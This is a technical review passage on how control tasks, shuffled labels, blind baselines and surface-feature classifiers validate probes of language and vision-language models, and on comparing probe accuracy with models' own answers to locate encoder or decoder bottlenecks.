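Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the first of these controls for language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their main real task was part-of-speech tagging. For the control, they gave each distinct word one random tag out of 45, as Voita and Titov later did, so "table" might count as a preposition throughout the corpus. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

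| Probe on the first layer of ELMo | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 on the arbitrary ones, so its small advantage on the real tags may come from greater capacity. Dropout, the usual way to regularize such probes, slightly reduced its selectivity, to 4.1. Shrinking the hidden layer was much better at raising selectivity.

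Selectivity can be negative. On the task of finding the word that another word depends on grammatically, the large network scored 92.3%, but it scored 93.0% on the control. That control had only three possible rules per word (attach to itself, to the first word or to the last), which probably made it easier than choosing among 45 tags. Selectivities from different tasks are therefore hard to compare.

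Hewitt and Liang also point out that control accuracy has a ceiling. If a share $r$ of the test items are words that occurred in training, and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing, the best possible score is

$$A_{\max} = r + (1-r)\,c$$

In ordinary text most words recur, so $r$ is close to 1 and a probe that memorises well can score highly.

A selective probe may still rely on the wrong feature. The pedestrian probe in the previous section relied partly on the background, but it could still have high selectivity because the background helps predict the real labels and not arbitrary ones.

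### Control accuracy also depends on the model

Control tasks are supposed to measure what the probe learns by itself, but accuracy on them can also depend on the model's parameters. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, gave each distinct word a random tag and compared how accurately probes predicted the tags from GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and from a copy with randomly reset parameters. The reset lowered accuracy from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear probe and from 69.6% to 45.7% for a neural network. For their own method, which trains a prefix to the model's input instead of a separate classifier, accuracy fell from 74.5% to 7.7%.

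The two controls also ranked the methods differently. The prefix method had the lowest selectivity of the three, at 19.8 points compared with 40.8 for the linear probe. But it did best on the reset model, where lower accuracy is better. Its accuracy on the real tags there was only 13.1%, about the same as always choosing the most common tag, while the linear probe reached 38.8%.

The objection seems right. Control accuracy measures how easily a particular probe can tell items apart in a particular representation, and Hewitt and Liang's own comparison of layers depends on this. A linear probe had slightly lower accuracy on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), which they explain by saying that word identity is harder to read from the second layer.

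Selectivity, the difference between a probe's task accuracy and its control accuracy, can rise even when the probe gets worse at its task. Suppose a probe scores 95% on clear images with a control accuracy of 70%, and 85% on foggy images with a control accuracy of 50%. Selectivity rises from 25 to 35 points because fog makes individual scenes harder to recognise, which lowers control accuracy more than task accuracy. Robustness studies should therefore report both accuracies as well as the difference.

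The reset copy of GPT-2 is an untrained baseline, and results from such baselines depend heavily on what is reset. Hewitt and Liang put an untrained network on top of ELMo's existing word embeddings, and a linear probe on it reached 96.3%, almost as high as on the trained second layer. Li and colleagues reset everything and got 38.8%, against 89.6% for the trained model. In a VLM, one could reset the encoder, the projector or the decoder, and each choice tests something different. If a probe does well on an untrained encoder, pixel-level properties such as colour and layout probably suffice for the task. If it does badly, training has made something easier to decode, though that could be the buildings around the pedestrian rather than the pedestrian.

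### Shuffled labels on distinct images

VLM studies often cite Hewitt and Liang for a different procedure. They shuffle the labels among the images, retrain the probe, and check that its accuracy on held-out images falls to chance. If every image occurs only once, $r$ is zero and the ceiling is $c$. No probe of any size can beat guessing in expectation, because the test labels are unrelated to the images. A held-out score near chance therefore doesn't measure the probe's capacity.

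Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*, found that probes retrained on permuted labels scored at chance on held-out scenes. They took this to rule out memorisation, but a probe that had memorised every permuted training label would also have scored at chance on those scenes.

Capacity does affect training accuracy, and *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses this effect. It attaches a classifier to an image network, gives the training images random labels, and measures how many of those labels the classifier recovers. The classifier recovers far more when its hidden layer is sufficiently large.

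Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, rely on shuffled labels to support their main result, that probes on visual features often beat the VLM's own answers. These are their control accuracies for the model LLaVA-NEXT:

| Task | Encoder | Projector | Decoder output | Guessing among equal classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects, 15 classes | 10.4% | 10.6% | 15.5% | 6.7% |
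| Dog breeds, 15 classes | 4.7% | 6.1% | 4.9% | 6.7% |
| Spatial relation, 4 classes | 25.4% | 23.6% | 22.5% | 25% |
| Counting, 4 classes | 23.8% | 25.7% | 9.0% | 25% |

They take the low scores as evidence that their probing method is valid, but Cover's count shows why that doesn't follow. The spatial probe on the encoder had 13,500 training scenes and about 1,025 weights per class, so it could have fitted only a tiny fraction of random labellings. The dog-breed probe on the decoder had 1,500 training images and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so it could have fitted any labelling. Despite this difference in capacity relative to the data, both control scores are close to guessing, at 25.4% for the spatial probe and 4.9% for the dog-breed probe.

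Two other results in the table need a different explanation. All three scores for common objects are well above 6.7%, and with 2,100 test images the standard error is only about half a point. The classes probably differ in size. If so, a probe that has learned only the label frequencies will always output the most common class.

The 9.0% for counting is stranger, since it is about 17 standard errors below 25% on 2,160 test scenes. Any set of predictions should match about a quarter of the labels in a balanced test set after shuffling. Chandhok and colleagues don't explain the figure, but they may have shuffled only the training labels. Images with the same number of objects have similar activations, so a probe trained on shuffled labels may assign most of them the same wrong number. Its accuracy on the true labels could then be far above or below 25%.

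Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling (2026), in *CARD*, used permuted labels in a study of whether VLMs keep track of what characters in a grid world have seen. Their probes distinguish statements that match a scenario from statements that don't. For three models, average accuracy was between 91.6% and 100% with true labels and between 47.4% and 52.0% with permuted ones. Majumdar and colleagues mistakenly argue that if the probes were exploiting spurious correlations, the permuted-label probes should also have done well. Permuting the labels breaks their link with any spurious feature as well as with belief, so a probe that only detected a tell-tale phrase would also score 100% with true labels and about 50% with permuted ones.

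Other VLM papers interpret the control similarly. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) assigns a fixed random letter from A to D to each question in a visual benchmark and attributes any above-chance accuracy to probe capacity. But five-fold cross-validation keeps each test question out of the training folds, so the probe can't memorise its random letter. The reported selectivity of more than 25 points is therefore roughly the probe's margin over guessing.

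*To See or To Please* (2026) uses a random-label control to address the worry that probes can separate any two input distributions. Its probes distinguish real images from missing or noisy ones with at least 99% accuracy at their best layer, but average between 47.8% and 48.6% when real images are labeled at random. Random labels split one image set into two halves from the same distribution, so the control doesn't show whether the probes would separate any two different distributions. A better test would use two sets of photographs that differ in something irrelevant, such as brightness.

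Shuffled labels are still useful for finding faults in the procedure. Held-out accuracy with shuffled labels will rise above chance if some test examples were also in the training set with the same labels, or if the researcher picked the best layer by its test score. The best of 1,000 useless probes, each scored on 100 balanced test images, would get about 66 right by luck. In CARD, the best single attention head reached 56.0% with permuted labels, although the averages were near 50%. Repeating the entire selection with shuffled labels shows how much of the best score is due to luck.

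Shuffling labels image by image does not reveal one important kind of leakage, which occurs when near-duplicate images fall on opposite sides of the train-test split. Suppose two almost identical photographs of a street are separated in this way. Shuffling gives them independent labels, so recognising the street doesn't help the probe and the control stays at chance. The true labels of the two photographs are probably the same, so recognising the street does help when the probe is trained on those.

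### What a control task for images needs

Arbitrary labels can measure capacity only if something in the images recurs, as words do in text. A researcher could render 200 street locations ten times each, varying the weather, traffic and camera angle, and assign each location one random label. The probe trains on seven renderings of every location and is scored on the other three. Because $r$ is then 1, a perfect score is possible, and control accuracy measures how well the probe can recognise a location and remember its label. The real task should use the same split so that the two scores are comparable.

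That split is a poor choice for the main result, however, because the probe could identify the location and predict from whether it usually had a pedestrian in the training data. Keeping all renderings of a location on the same side of the split prevents this. Ma and colleagues split by scene, and Theodoridis and colleagues split by whole simulated town.

The control task stops working under such a split, because $r$ is zero again and no probe can predict the random labels of new locations. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of character counting in language models, gives this as a reason for omitting the control, since its test words are all new. The argument is sound for memorisation, but new test words don't prevent a probe from using a correlate such as word length.

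It is best to use both splits, taking the control accuracy from the one with recurring locations and reporting the real-task accuracy from the one with new locations. If the probe does much better on the real task when locations recur, it was probably recognising places. Even the split with new locations doesn't rule out every shortcut, since a feature that appears with pedestrians in every town, such as a pavement, will also help the probe in new towns.

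### Removing the image

Other controls test whether the probe's accuracy depends on the image. Ma and colleagues asked VLMs whether one object was to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind another. They selected cases in which a model answered correctly when given two options but failed when given a third spatial word as well. A linear probe at the last token of the prompt still identified the true relation in 99.8% of the failures. When a blank canvas replaced the image and the prompts stayed the same, accuracy fell to 13.7%, so the text alone evidently doesn't explain the probe's success.

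The right baseline is one third rather than the 25% of a four-way guess, because the prompts listed three options, one of them correct. The probe's 13.7% accuracy on blank canvases is below both figures, so its errors were systematic. Because blank canvases are unlike ordinary images, a probe fitted on ordinary images may fail on them even when the text contains a clue. Refitting the probe on activations from blank images would test for such clues properly. Another option is to pair each question with a photograph from a different question, which keeps the image statistics normal.

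Blind baselines apply the same idea to a system's answers. Chandhok and colleagues gave their questions, without the images, to Vicuna, the language model on which LLaVA-1.5 is built. Vicuna scored 25.6% on spatial relations and 8.7% on common objects, while LLaVA-1.5 with the images scored 63.0% and 90.2%. The gap was smaller on dog breeds, where Vicuna scored 11.6% and LLaVA-1.5 scored 19.9%, so more than a third of LLaVA-1.5's margin over guessing was available without the image. Running LLaVA-1.5 itself without an image would be a stricter test, because its further training on questions about images may have made it better at guessing common answers. For a probe on decoder activations, the equivalent baseline is a probe trained on activations from the question alone. A probe on a standard vision encoder needs only the label frequencies as its blind baseline, because the question never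 enters the encoder.

### Classifiers on surface features

Sometimes a probe succeeds by using a clue in the image or wording that has nothing to do with the property being probed. Whenever a probe has to separate two sets of items, Braun asks for two controls: a random-label task and the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the sets. Ideally, someone who saw only the items could not tell which set each came from. Braun cites tests for detecting training data that fall far short of this ideal. Their two sets of texts came from different periods, so a classifier could separate them without access to the language model.

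For images, a surface classifier could use average brightness, colour histograms or the density of edges. Its score shows how accurate the probe could have been using only such features, though the probe may have used something else. If the classifier is weak, a low score does little to rule out that the probe relied on them.

Researchers can also remove the suspicious feature and check whether the probe stays accurate, which CARD does well. Some of its captions contained an extra clause saying what a character couldn't see, and some scenarios used a partly hidden view rather than the full one. When Majumdar and colleagues used the full view and the original caption for both classes, the best probe stayed within two points of its earlier accuracy. When they inserted the clause without changing the perspective, accuracy stayed near chance. These tests address the objection that permuting the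 labels could not. The true and false statements still differed in wording, so a run with blank images would be a sensible addition.

### A worked case: Mirage Probes

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these controls. VLMs sometimes confidently answer a question about an image when no image is present, which is called a mirage. Ben-Levi and colleagues asked whether something similar happens when the image is present, and whether a probe can detect it from the activations.

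To label the responses, they first ran each question with and without its image. They called the with-image response mirage-like if both runs gave the same answer in similar words (a cosine similarity of word counts above 0.7), and non-mirage-like if the run without the image produced a statement that the question couldn't be answered or that visual information was missing. They set ambiguous cases aside. The label is a rough proxy, as they acknowledge. On a yes-or-no question about an X-ray, a model that uses the image will often give the same answer it would have given without it.

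To prevent the topic from revealing the label, they had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times. Where rephrasing changed the label, they took one mirage-like and one non-mirage-like response from the group. Each pair has the same image and nearly the same question. They trained probes on these pairs and tested them on up to 100 held-out responses, half from each class. As a text baseline, they trained a Naive Bayes classifier on the words and two-word phrases in the responses.

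The results below are for two models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL, on radiology questions (VQA-RAD), college-level questions (MMMU-Pro) and expert medical questions (MedXpertQA). The probes read the residual stream, the main sequence of activations running through the decoder.

| Model and benchmark | Word classifier | Linear probe | Probe on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis, VQA-RAD | 61.9% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
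| Ovis, MMMU-Pro | 57.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% |
| Ovis, MedXpertQA | 66.7% | 68.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen, VQA-RAD | 59.1% | 72.0% | 96.0% |
| Qwen, MMMU-Pro | 54.8% | 57.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen, MedXpertQA | 45.5% | 57.2% | 76.2% |

The pairing helped, because without it readers could easily have mistaken a difference in wording for a finding about the model. When Ben-Levi and colleagues trained on all labelled responses instead of pairs, the word classifier scored between 67.5% and 81.5% on the individual benchmarks and beat the linear residual-stream probe on every one.

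With paired examples, the linear probe beats the word classifier in every case, but Ben-Levi and colleagues go too far in concluding "with high confidence" that it detects deeper features. Some margins are tiny, and 100 test examples give a standard error of four or five points. For Ovis on MedXpertQA, there were only 18 paired training examples. The word classifier, naive Bayes, is also weak when trained on so little text, and it was given only the responses. A rephrased question that mentions the image explicitly may be more likely to make a model object when the image is missing, and the decoder's activations over the response can carry traces of that phrasing. The baseline should therefore include the question and preferably use a stronger text classifier. The clearest evidence is on VQA-RAD, where the linear probe leads by about 13 points for both models.

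Ben-Levi and colleagues also report no detectable signal in the vision encoder or projector. This is unavoidable for the paired data, because both members of a pair have the same image and the encoder doesn't receive the question, so its activations are identical for the two classes.

The rise from 75.0% to 97.4% comes from changing the probe's input. The last column uses, for each example, the activations with the image minus the activations without it:

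$$\Delta h = h^{\mathrm{img}} - h^{\varnothing}$$

The probe's input is the difference in activations between two runs on the same question, one with the image and one without. The label was defined from the same two runs, which makes the task much easier. Ben-Levi and colleagues extract activations by feeding the whole conversation, including the model's response, back through the model. The without-image activations therefore appear to cover the text that determined the label, either a confident answer or a complaint that the image is missing. Mirage-like examples also had to have similar responses in both runs, which should tend to make their activation differences smaller. A simple text search of the without-image response would identify the non-mirage class perfectly, because that is how the class was defined.

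The 97.4% is therefore weak evidence of what the model represents when it has the image. The 75.0% is the relevant figure, because that probe uses only the with-image run. An engineer could use the difference probe as a detector, but it needs a second run without the image, and with both runs available, comparing the responses directly would be simpler.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that VQA-RAD gives the best results because mirages come in two kinds. In one, the model answers from textual clues. In the other, it behaves as if it had seen an image that was never there. They measure how much the question text helps with

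$$\mathrm{PHI}(Q) = \log p(a^{*} \mid Q) - \log p(a^{*} \mid Q_{\varnothing})$$

where $a^{*}$ is the correct answer and $Q_{\varnothing}$ is an empty prompt such as "What is the answer?". This is a blind baseline expressed in log-probability. For Ovis it averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA but −0.41 on VQA-RAD, where the question text made the correct answer less likely. That fits the idea of two kinds, which they present as a hypothesis. A more direct test gave it no support. They had GPT-5-mini sort the MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA questions by whether a person would need the image, and trained a separate probe on each group. If the groups had contained different kinds of mirage, separating them should have made the probes more accurate, but accuracy stayed between 58% and 61%.

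## Comparing probes along the model with the model's own answers

Once a probe has passed the relevant controls, researchers can compare its score with the model's own answers to the same questions. If a probe on the vision encoder identifies a dog's breed and the model names the wrong one, this suggests that the fault lies after the encoder. Several studies have drawn that conclusion from ordinary, uncorrupted images. The inference is uncertain, though, because the probe and the model are tested under different conditions. The probe has been trained on labelled examples of the task, and the model usually hasn't. A probe on the encoder also doesn't receive the question, as the model does.

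### From the encoder to the written answer

Chandhok and colleagues trained linear probes at three points in four VLMs, always on the average of the token vectors. They also put the same tasks to the models as questions with the possible answers listed. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Task | Encoder probe | Projector probe | Decoder probe | Written answer | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
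| Common objects | 96.8% | 95.8% | 91.1% | 90.2% | 6.7% |
| Dog breeds | 91.9% | 88.7% | 25.9% | 19.9% | 6.7% |
| Bird species | 92.2% | 87.3% | 34.1% | 34.6% | 6.7% |
| Counting, one to four | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% | 25% |
| Spatial relation | 50.2% | 51.0% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 25% |

Accuracy on dog breeds falls by 72 points between the encoder and the model's answer, almost entirely after the projector. Chandhok and colleagues attribute the drop to the stage at which the projector and decoder train together, because only 0.17% of LLaVA-1.5's data for that stage concerned dog breeds. A larger decoder narrows the gap but doesn't close it. LLaVA-NEXT, a related model, had an answer accuracy of 31.0% with 7 billion parameters and 49.4% with 34 billion, while the accuracy of its encoder probes stayed at about 90%.

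The decoder probe is less informative than its place in the table suggests. It reads the vectors of the response tokens, where the model has already mostly settled on an answer, so for LLaVA-1.5 its accuracy is always within six points of the written answer's. It can't show whether the breed information was lost early in the decoder or remained unused in the visual tokens. The probe is more useful when its result differs from the answer. BLIP-2, which wasn't trained to follow instructions, named 59.0% of objects correctly in simple synthetic scenes, but a probe on its response tokens reached 87.0%, so much of its error probably came from choosing and wording the answer.

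The results for CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, give a rough idea of how much of the 72 points comes from the probe's training. CLIP's encoder is similar to LLaVA-1.5's, and CLIP can classify a picture without a probe by choosing the class whose caption matches it most closely.

| Task | CLIP with a trained probe | CLIP with captions only |
|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | 94.0% | 84.0% |
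| Bird species | 95.0% | 71.0% |
| Counting | 93.5% | 49.0% |

On dog breeds, training a probe adds only 10 points, so the probe's training can't explain why LLaVA-1.5 is right only 19.9% of the time. A system that has learned which names go with which pictures can easily get the breed names from this kind of encoder. On counting, by contrast, training adds 44.5 points, and LLaVA-1.5's written answers, at 81.0%, are far better than CLIP's untrained ones. The 12-point gap between LLaVA-1.5's encoder probe and its answers is therefore weak evidence that the decoder loses count information.

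### Direct readouts and their hidden help

Reading the encoder without training anything removes the training advantage more cleanly. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) does this for five of six visual tasks. In three of them, the task is to find which of four points in one picture corresponds to a marked point in another. The readout picks the point whose encoder vector is most similar to the marked point's. For art style, it compares how features occur together across each picture, and for the odd object out, it picks the picture least like the others. The sixth task, judging which of two objects is closer, needed a component trained to predict depth.

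They paired each of four encoders with Vicuna. The results below are for DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text.

| Task | Direct readout | VLM's answer | Answer with a blank image | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same object part | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% | 25% |
| Same point in another view or light | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% | 25% |
| Part with the same function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% | 25% |
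| Closer object | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% | 50% |
| Same art style | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% | 50% |
| Odd object out | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% | 25–33% |

The encoders also ranked differently when used in a VLM. DINOv2 had the best direct readout on five of the six tasks, but the VLM built on it was never the best of the four. A benchmark of finished VLMs is therefore a poor guide to which encoder holds the most visual information.

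Some of the accuracies are below chance, which suggests a language prior. A model that always chose the same letter would be right only as often as that letter was correct, which can be well under 25% of the time. Fu and colleagues found that the models chose letters with nearly the same frequencies when the image was blank. Similar frequencies don't prove that a model ignores the image, since two runs can choose each letter the same number of times and still disagree on every question. But accuracy was also close to its blank-image level, so the most likely explanation is that the models ignored the image.

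They considered three explanations for the drop. The first was that visual information degrades as it passes through the model. To test this, they applied the training-free readouts to the visual tokens after the projector and in the decoder's layers, on four tasks. The readouts mostly worked as well as before. The main exception was DINOv2, whose performance dropped sharply in the decoder's last layer on two tasks. The second explanation was that the prompt was badly worded, but adding one, five or ten trainable vectors in front of it, fitted on 1,000 examples, barely helped. The remaining explanation was that the language model has a limited ability to use the visual information.

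To test this third explanation, they fine-tuned the encoder, the projector and the language model separately, each with 5,000 examples per task and 16.7 million trainable parameters. Tuning the language model gave the largest gains on most tasks. It also did the most to bring the frequencies of the letters the model chose closer to those of the correct answers. They measured this gap with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of frequencies. For matching points across views, the distance was 0.494 before tuning, 0.500 after tuning the encoder, 0.364 after tuning the projector and 0.121 after tuning the language model. Tuning the language model also increased its attention to the labelled points.

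That last result points to a difference not shown in the accuracy table. The direct readout needs no training, but the researcher tells it which patches contain the five points. The VLM has to find the points itself, read their letters, compare the right places and answer with a letter. Its decoder could fail at any of these steps even if it could easily compare two vectors.

The fine-tuning result also needs careful interpretation, because the part that is easiest to repair may not be the part at fault. If a model encodes two pictures separately, only the decoder can compare them, so tuning the encoder was unlikely to help as much as tuning the decoder. Fu and colleagues also report that only the projector was trained when these VLMs were built, which makes it less surprising that the decoder can't use images. But they found the same kind of drop in three widely used VLMs whose makers had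 trained more of the model, so the problem isn't confined to that unusual setup. I think their main conclusion holds for these tasks, in the limited sense that the encoder output would support much better answers than the models give.

### Giving the model the same training

Another way to make the comparison fair is to train the model on the task as well. Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026), in *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, did so with yes-or-no questions about shapes, words, page layouts and charts. They probed every decoder layer of three VLMs and defined the gap as

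$$\mathrm{Gap} = \max_{l} A_{\mathrm{probe}}(l) - A_{\mathrm{answer}}$$

where $l$ runs over the layers. The best probe beat the answers for every model and task, and often did so in a layer well before the last. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, they then fine-tuned all the decoder's layers on each task, with these results:

| Task | Best probe, before | Answer, before | Best probe, after | Answer, after | Gap, before and after |
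|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | 92.8% | 68.0% | 96.6% | 92.3% | 24.8 → 4.3 |
| Word recognition | 79.8% | 54.4% | 84.4% | 68.1% | 25.4 → 16.3 |
| Page structure | 92.9% | 66.5% | 92.9% | 83.4% | 26.4 → 9.5 |
| Charts | 70.5% | 63.3% | 72.2% | 66.5% | 7.1 → 5.6 |

Training the model on the task closed most of the original gap on colour and shape. Kawasaki and colleagues emphasise the gap that remained and conclude that a lack of such training can't fully explain it. However, their training was quite light, with at most about 490 updates at a very low learning rate (ten passes through up to 100,000 examples in batches of 2,048). More training might have closed more of the gap. They also report that tuning selected middle layers works better than tuning all layers. The best choice of layers for each task did beat full tuning, but no single choice did so on all four tasks.

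The way they chose the questions may have inflated the gap. They kept only items that Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a smaller model from the same family, had got wrong, which removed 78% of the data. The larger model probably shares some of those weaknesses. Also, if the small model had answered the same yes-or-no questions, the correct label was always the opposite of its answer, so a probe could do well by detecting what misleads Qwen models and reversing the answer they would give. The filtering step differed between tasks, so this can't explain the whole gap, but I would want to see it measured on unfiltered questions.

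The same pattern appears outside images. Billa (2026), in *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding*, trained probes at four points in two speech models and three VLMs, for properties such as the words spoken, the speaker's identity and emotion, and the objects in a picture. At the last layer of one VLM, a probe classified objects into 69 categories with 79.2% accuracy. In the speech model Ultravox, a probe recognised six emotions with 55.7% accuracy, but the model's own answers were right 17.3% of the time, about the same as guessing. Billa then trained the decoder to name emotions using LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

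| Ultravox | Emotion probe | Emotion answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.7% | 17.3% |
| After training | 63.2% | 61.8% |

After training, the score for the model's answers rose by 44.5 points, while the probe's score rose by only 7.5. Most of the information was already linearly decodable from the model's representations, but the model needed training to produce it in its answers.

Billa explains such gaps with a theory from communications engineering, in which a receiver designed for one kind of signal gets another. The language decoder assigns scores to possible answers by a fixed rule $q$, learned mainly from text. The inaccessible part of the information about a property $S$ in the activations $Z$ is

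$$\Delta(S) = I(Z;S) - \mathrm{GMI}(S \mid q)$$

where GMI, the generalised mutual information, is the most that a receiver with that fixed rule can extract. This fits the usable information of Xu and colleagues, with the set of allowed predictors reduced to one. Billa also proves a bound on how far GMI falls, which grows with the product of two quantities, the distance between the model's image or speech vectors and its text vectors, and the decoder's sensitivity to changes in its input.

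The bound is too loose to predict actual accuracies, so Billa uses the product only to rank models. Even the ranking is wrong in the most controlled comparison, between two VLMs that differ only in their encoder. The one with the larger product (53.7 against 20.2) degraded less. Billa attributes this to a decoder that responds more strongly to text-like vectors. If that is right, the product mixes harmful and useful sensitivity. The emotion experiment is better evidence for the general idea than the bound is.

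These results limit what we can conclude when a probe is more accurate than the model's own answers. Before the model is trained on the task, such a gap shows that the information is available but the model doesn't report it, perhaps only because it hasn't been trained to. A gap that remains after thorough training on the examples used to train the probe would be much stronger evidence of a defect in the decoder.

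### Spatial relations, where the answer beats the probe

LLaVA-1.5-13B does better than the probe on the spatial task, where the model has to say whether one object is left of, right of, above or below another.

| LLaVA-1.5-13B, spatial relation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Encoder probe | 50.5% |
| Projector probe | 49.0% |
| Decoder probe | 72.6% |
| Written answer | 74.0% |

Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the encoder loses spatial information and that the decoder makes up for some of the loss. They suggest that the training data is a cause, since about 0.2% of the encoder's captions concerned spatial arrangement, compared with about 35% of LLaVA-1.5's later training examples.

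The table rules out that conclusion, at least as a claim about what the encoder's output contains. Let $h$ be the full output of the encoder and $q$ the question. The model's answer is some function $g(h, q)$, because the image reaches the decoder only through $h$. The best possible predictor from $h$ and $q$ must be at least as accurate as $g$, so the encoder's output supports an accuracy of at least 74%. This is the data-processing inequality applied to one model. The argument would fail if the text gave the answers away, but Vicuna scored close to chance without the images, and the synthetic scenes place objects evenly in all four arrangements, so the probe missed information that the encoder's output contains.

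Average pooling is one likely reason, since it discards the positions of the patches. A simpler reason may be that the encoder never receives the question, which would limit any probe on the encoder, however powerful. If a picture shows a dog on the left and a cat on the right, the correct answer is "left" for the dog's position relative to the cat and "right" for the cat's position relative to the dog, but the encoder's activations are identical in both cases. If the dataset uses both orders equally often, a probe can at best tell horizontal arrangements from vertical ones and then guess, which gives an accuracy of 50%.

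The eight encoder probes that Chandhok and colleagues report for this task, on several kinds of encoder, scored between 47.0% and 50.5%. The projector probes scored between 49.0% and 51.0%, except for InstructBLIP's, which scored 57.0%. InstructBLIP's projector is the only one that also takes the instruction text as input. The other probes may score near 50% because they have no information about which object's position they should describe relative to the other. The paper doesn't say how often each order of the two objects occurs, so this is a conjecture, but it is easy to check. If it is right, nearly all the probe's mistakes will be exact opposites, "left" for "right" or "above" for "below". A fair probe would also receive the names of the two objects, or would predict the relation for a fixed order, such as alphabetical.

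Kawasaki and colleagues had the same difficulty inside the decoder. Probes on the averaged image tokens mostly scored near 50% on their yes-or-no questions. They mention a possible reason, which is that the image comes before the question in the input. An image token can't contain the answer to "Is the background black?" if the model hasn't yet received that question. Dog breed labels avoid this problem because they depend only on the picture.

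There is also more direct evidence that encoders retain spatial direction. *Readout Blindness* (2026) reports accuracies between 77% and 87% for readouts of frozen encoders on spatial relations in COCO photographs, while the matching scores of BLIP, an image–text model, stayed within about a percentage point of 50%. So the spatial case is probably like the others, in that the encoder's output contains the information but systems differ in how well they use it.

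### Information that seems to vanish and return

A study of colour is an even clearer example of a probe score that is low at the encoder and high later, with no question involved. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) tested whether encoders associate objects with their typical colours, such as yellow for bananas, even when the picture is grey. They collected pictures of 708 kinds of object covering ten typical colours, removed the colour and evened out the brightness. They tested their colour probes only on kinds of object that the probes had not been trained on. The probes scored between 40.2% and 43.8% on five encoders, compared with 14.0% for always choosing the most common colour.

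Chen and colleagues also took photographs in which someone had changed an object's colour, and made those grey too. Probes could still predict the object's typical colour from the grey versions but couldn't recover the artificial one, so they were not picking up traces of the removed colour. They may have used the object's identity or features that go with it, such as texture. Chen and colleagues regard the link between these cues and typical colour as part of what they are studying.

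They then compared encoders before and after VLM training and probed the averaged visual tokens in the decoder. All figures are for the best layer.

| VLM and property | Original encoder | Encoder after VLM training | Visual tokens in the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo, object | 65.0% | 26.2% | 59.7% |
| Molmo, colour | 43.9% | 36.8% | 42.7% |
| mPLUG-Owl, object | 64.4% | 7.0% | 57.5% |
| mPLUG-Owl, colour | 43.0% | 30.8% | 40.6% |
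| PaliGemma, object | 73.3% | 71.5% | 69.9% |
| PaliGemma, colour | 43.3% | 42.9% | 43.2% |

mPLUG-Owl's decoder receives the image through the encoder, so whatever information allowed 57.5% accuracy must have passed through the encoder in a form that a linear probe on averaged patches couldn't read. Probing only the encoder would therefore have wrongly suggested that VLM training had removed its ability to tell objects apart. Most of the recovery occurs at the projector, and Chen and colleagues reasonably describe this as a change of format. Spatial ambiguity and a missing question can't explain the recovery, because the labels depend only on the picture and the type of probe is the same throughout.

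The written answers add little information about the encoder. When asked for an object's typical colour, Molmo was right 44.5% of the time, about the same as its probe, while PaliGemma was right only 4.1% of the time despite a probe score of 43.2%. When asked for the visible colour, for which the correct answer was always grey, the three models were right between 14.9% and 23.4% of the time. A model can recognise a banana and recall from text that bananas are yellow, which raises its score even if the encoder conveys only the object's identity. It can also use a colour word that the scoring doesn't accept, which lowers its score even if no information was lost.

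### Is the encoder or the decoder at fault?

*Eyes Wide Shut?*, an influential paper by Tong and colleagues (2024), attributed many failures of VLMs to shortcomings of their vision encoders. Chandhok and colleagues, who titled their paper in reply, accept this diagnosis for spatial relations but reject it for most other tasks. Fu and colleagues likewise place the problem in the language model. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about judging a surface's slant from its texture. It reports that slant could be decoded from the encoders of several VLMs, with a peak score of 0.997 for PaliGemma's, and places the bottleneck where vision meets language. The models did reasonably well after training on the task, so this may be another case of information that a model had never learned to report.

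Attention patterns offer weaker support for the same view. *Seeing but Not Believing* found that deeper decoder layers often attend to the relevant part of an image even when the model answers wrongly, but this doesn't establish that the model extracted the right information from that part.

The projector is a third candidate. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues check whether images that are close neighbours before projection remain neighbours afterwards. This measures how much the projector rearranges the images, which can happen without any loss of information. For example, stretching every vector along one direction can change which images are closest, but the stretch is reversible. When Chandhok and colleagues probed LLaVA-1.5, performance fell by at most about five points at the projector on any task. In mPLUG-Owl, the projector made objects far easier to decode.

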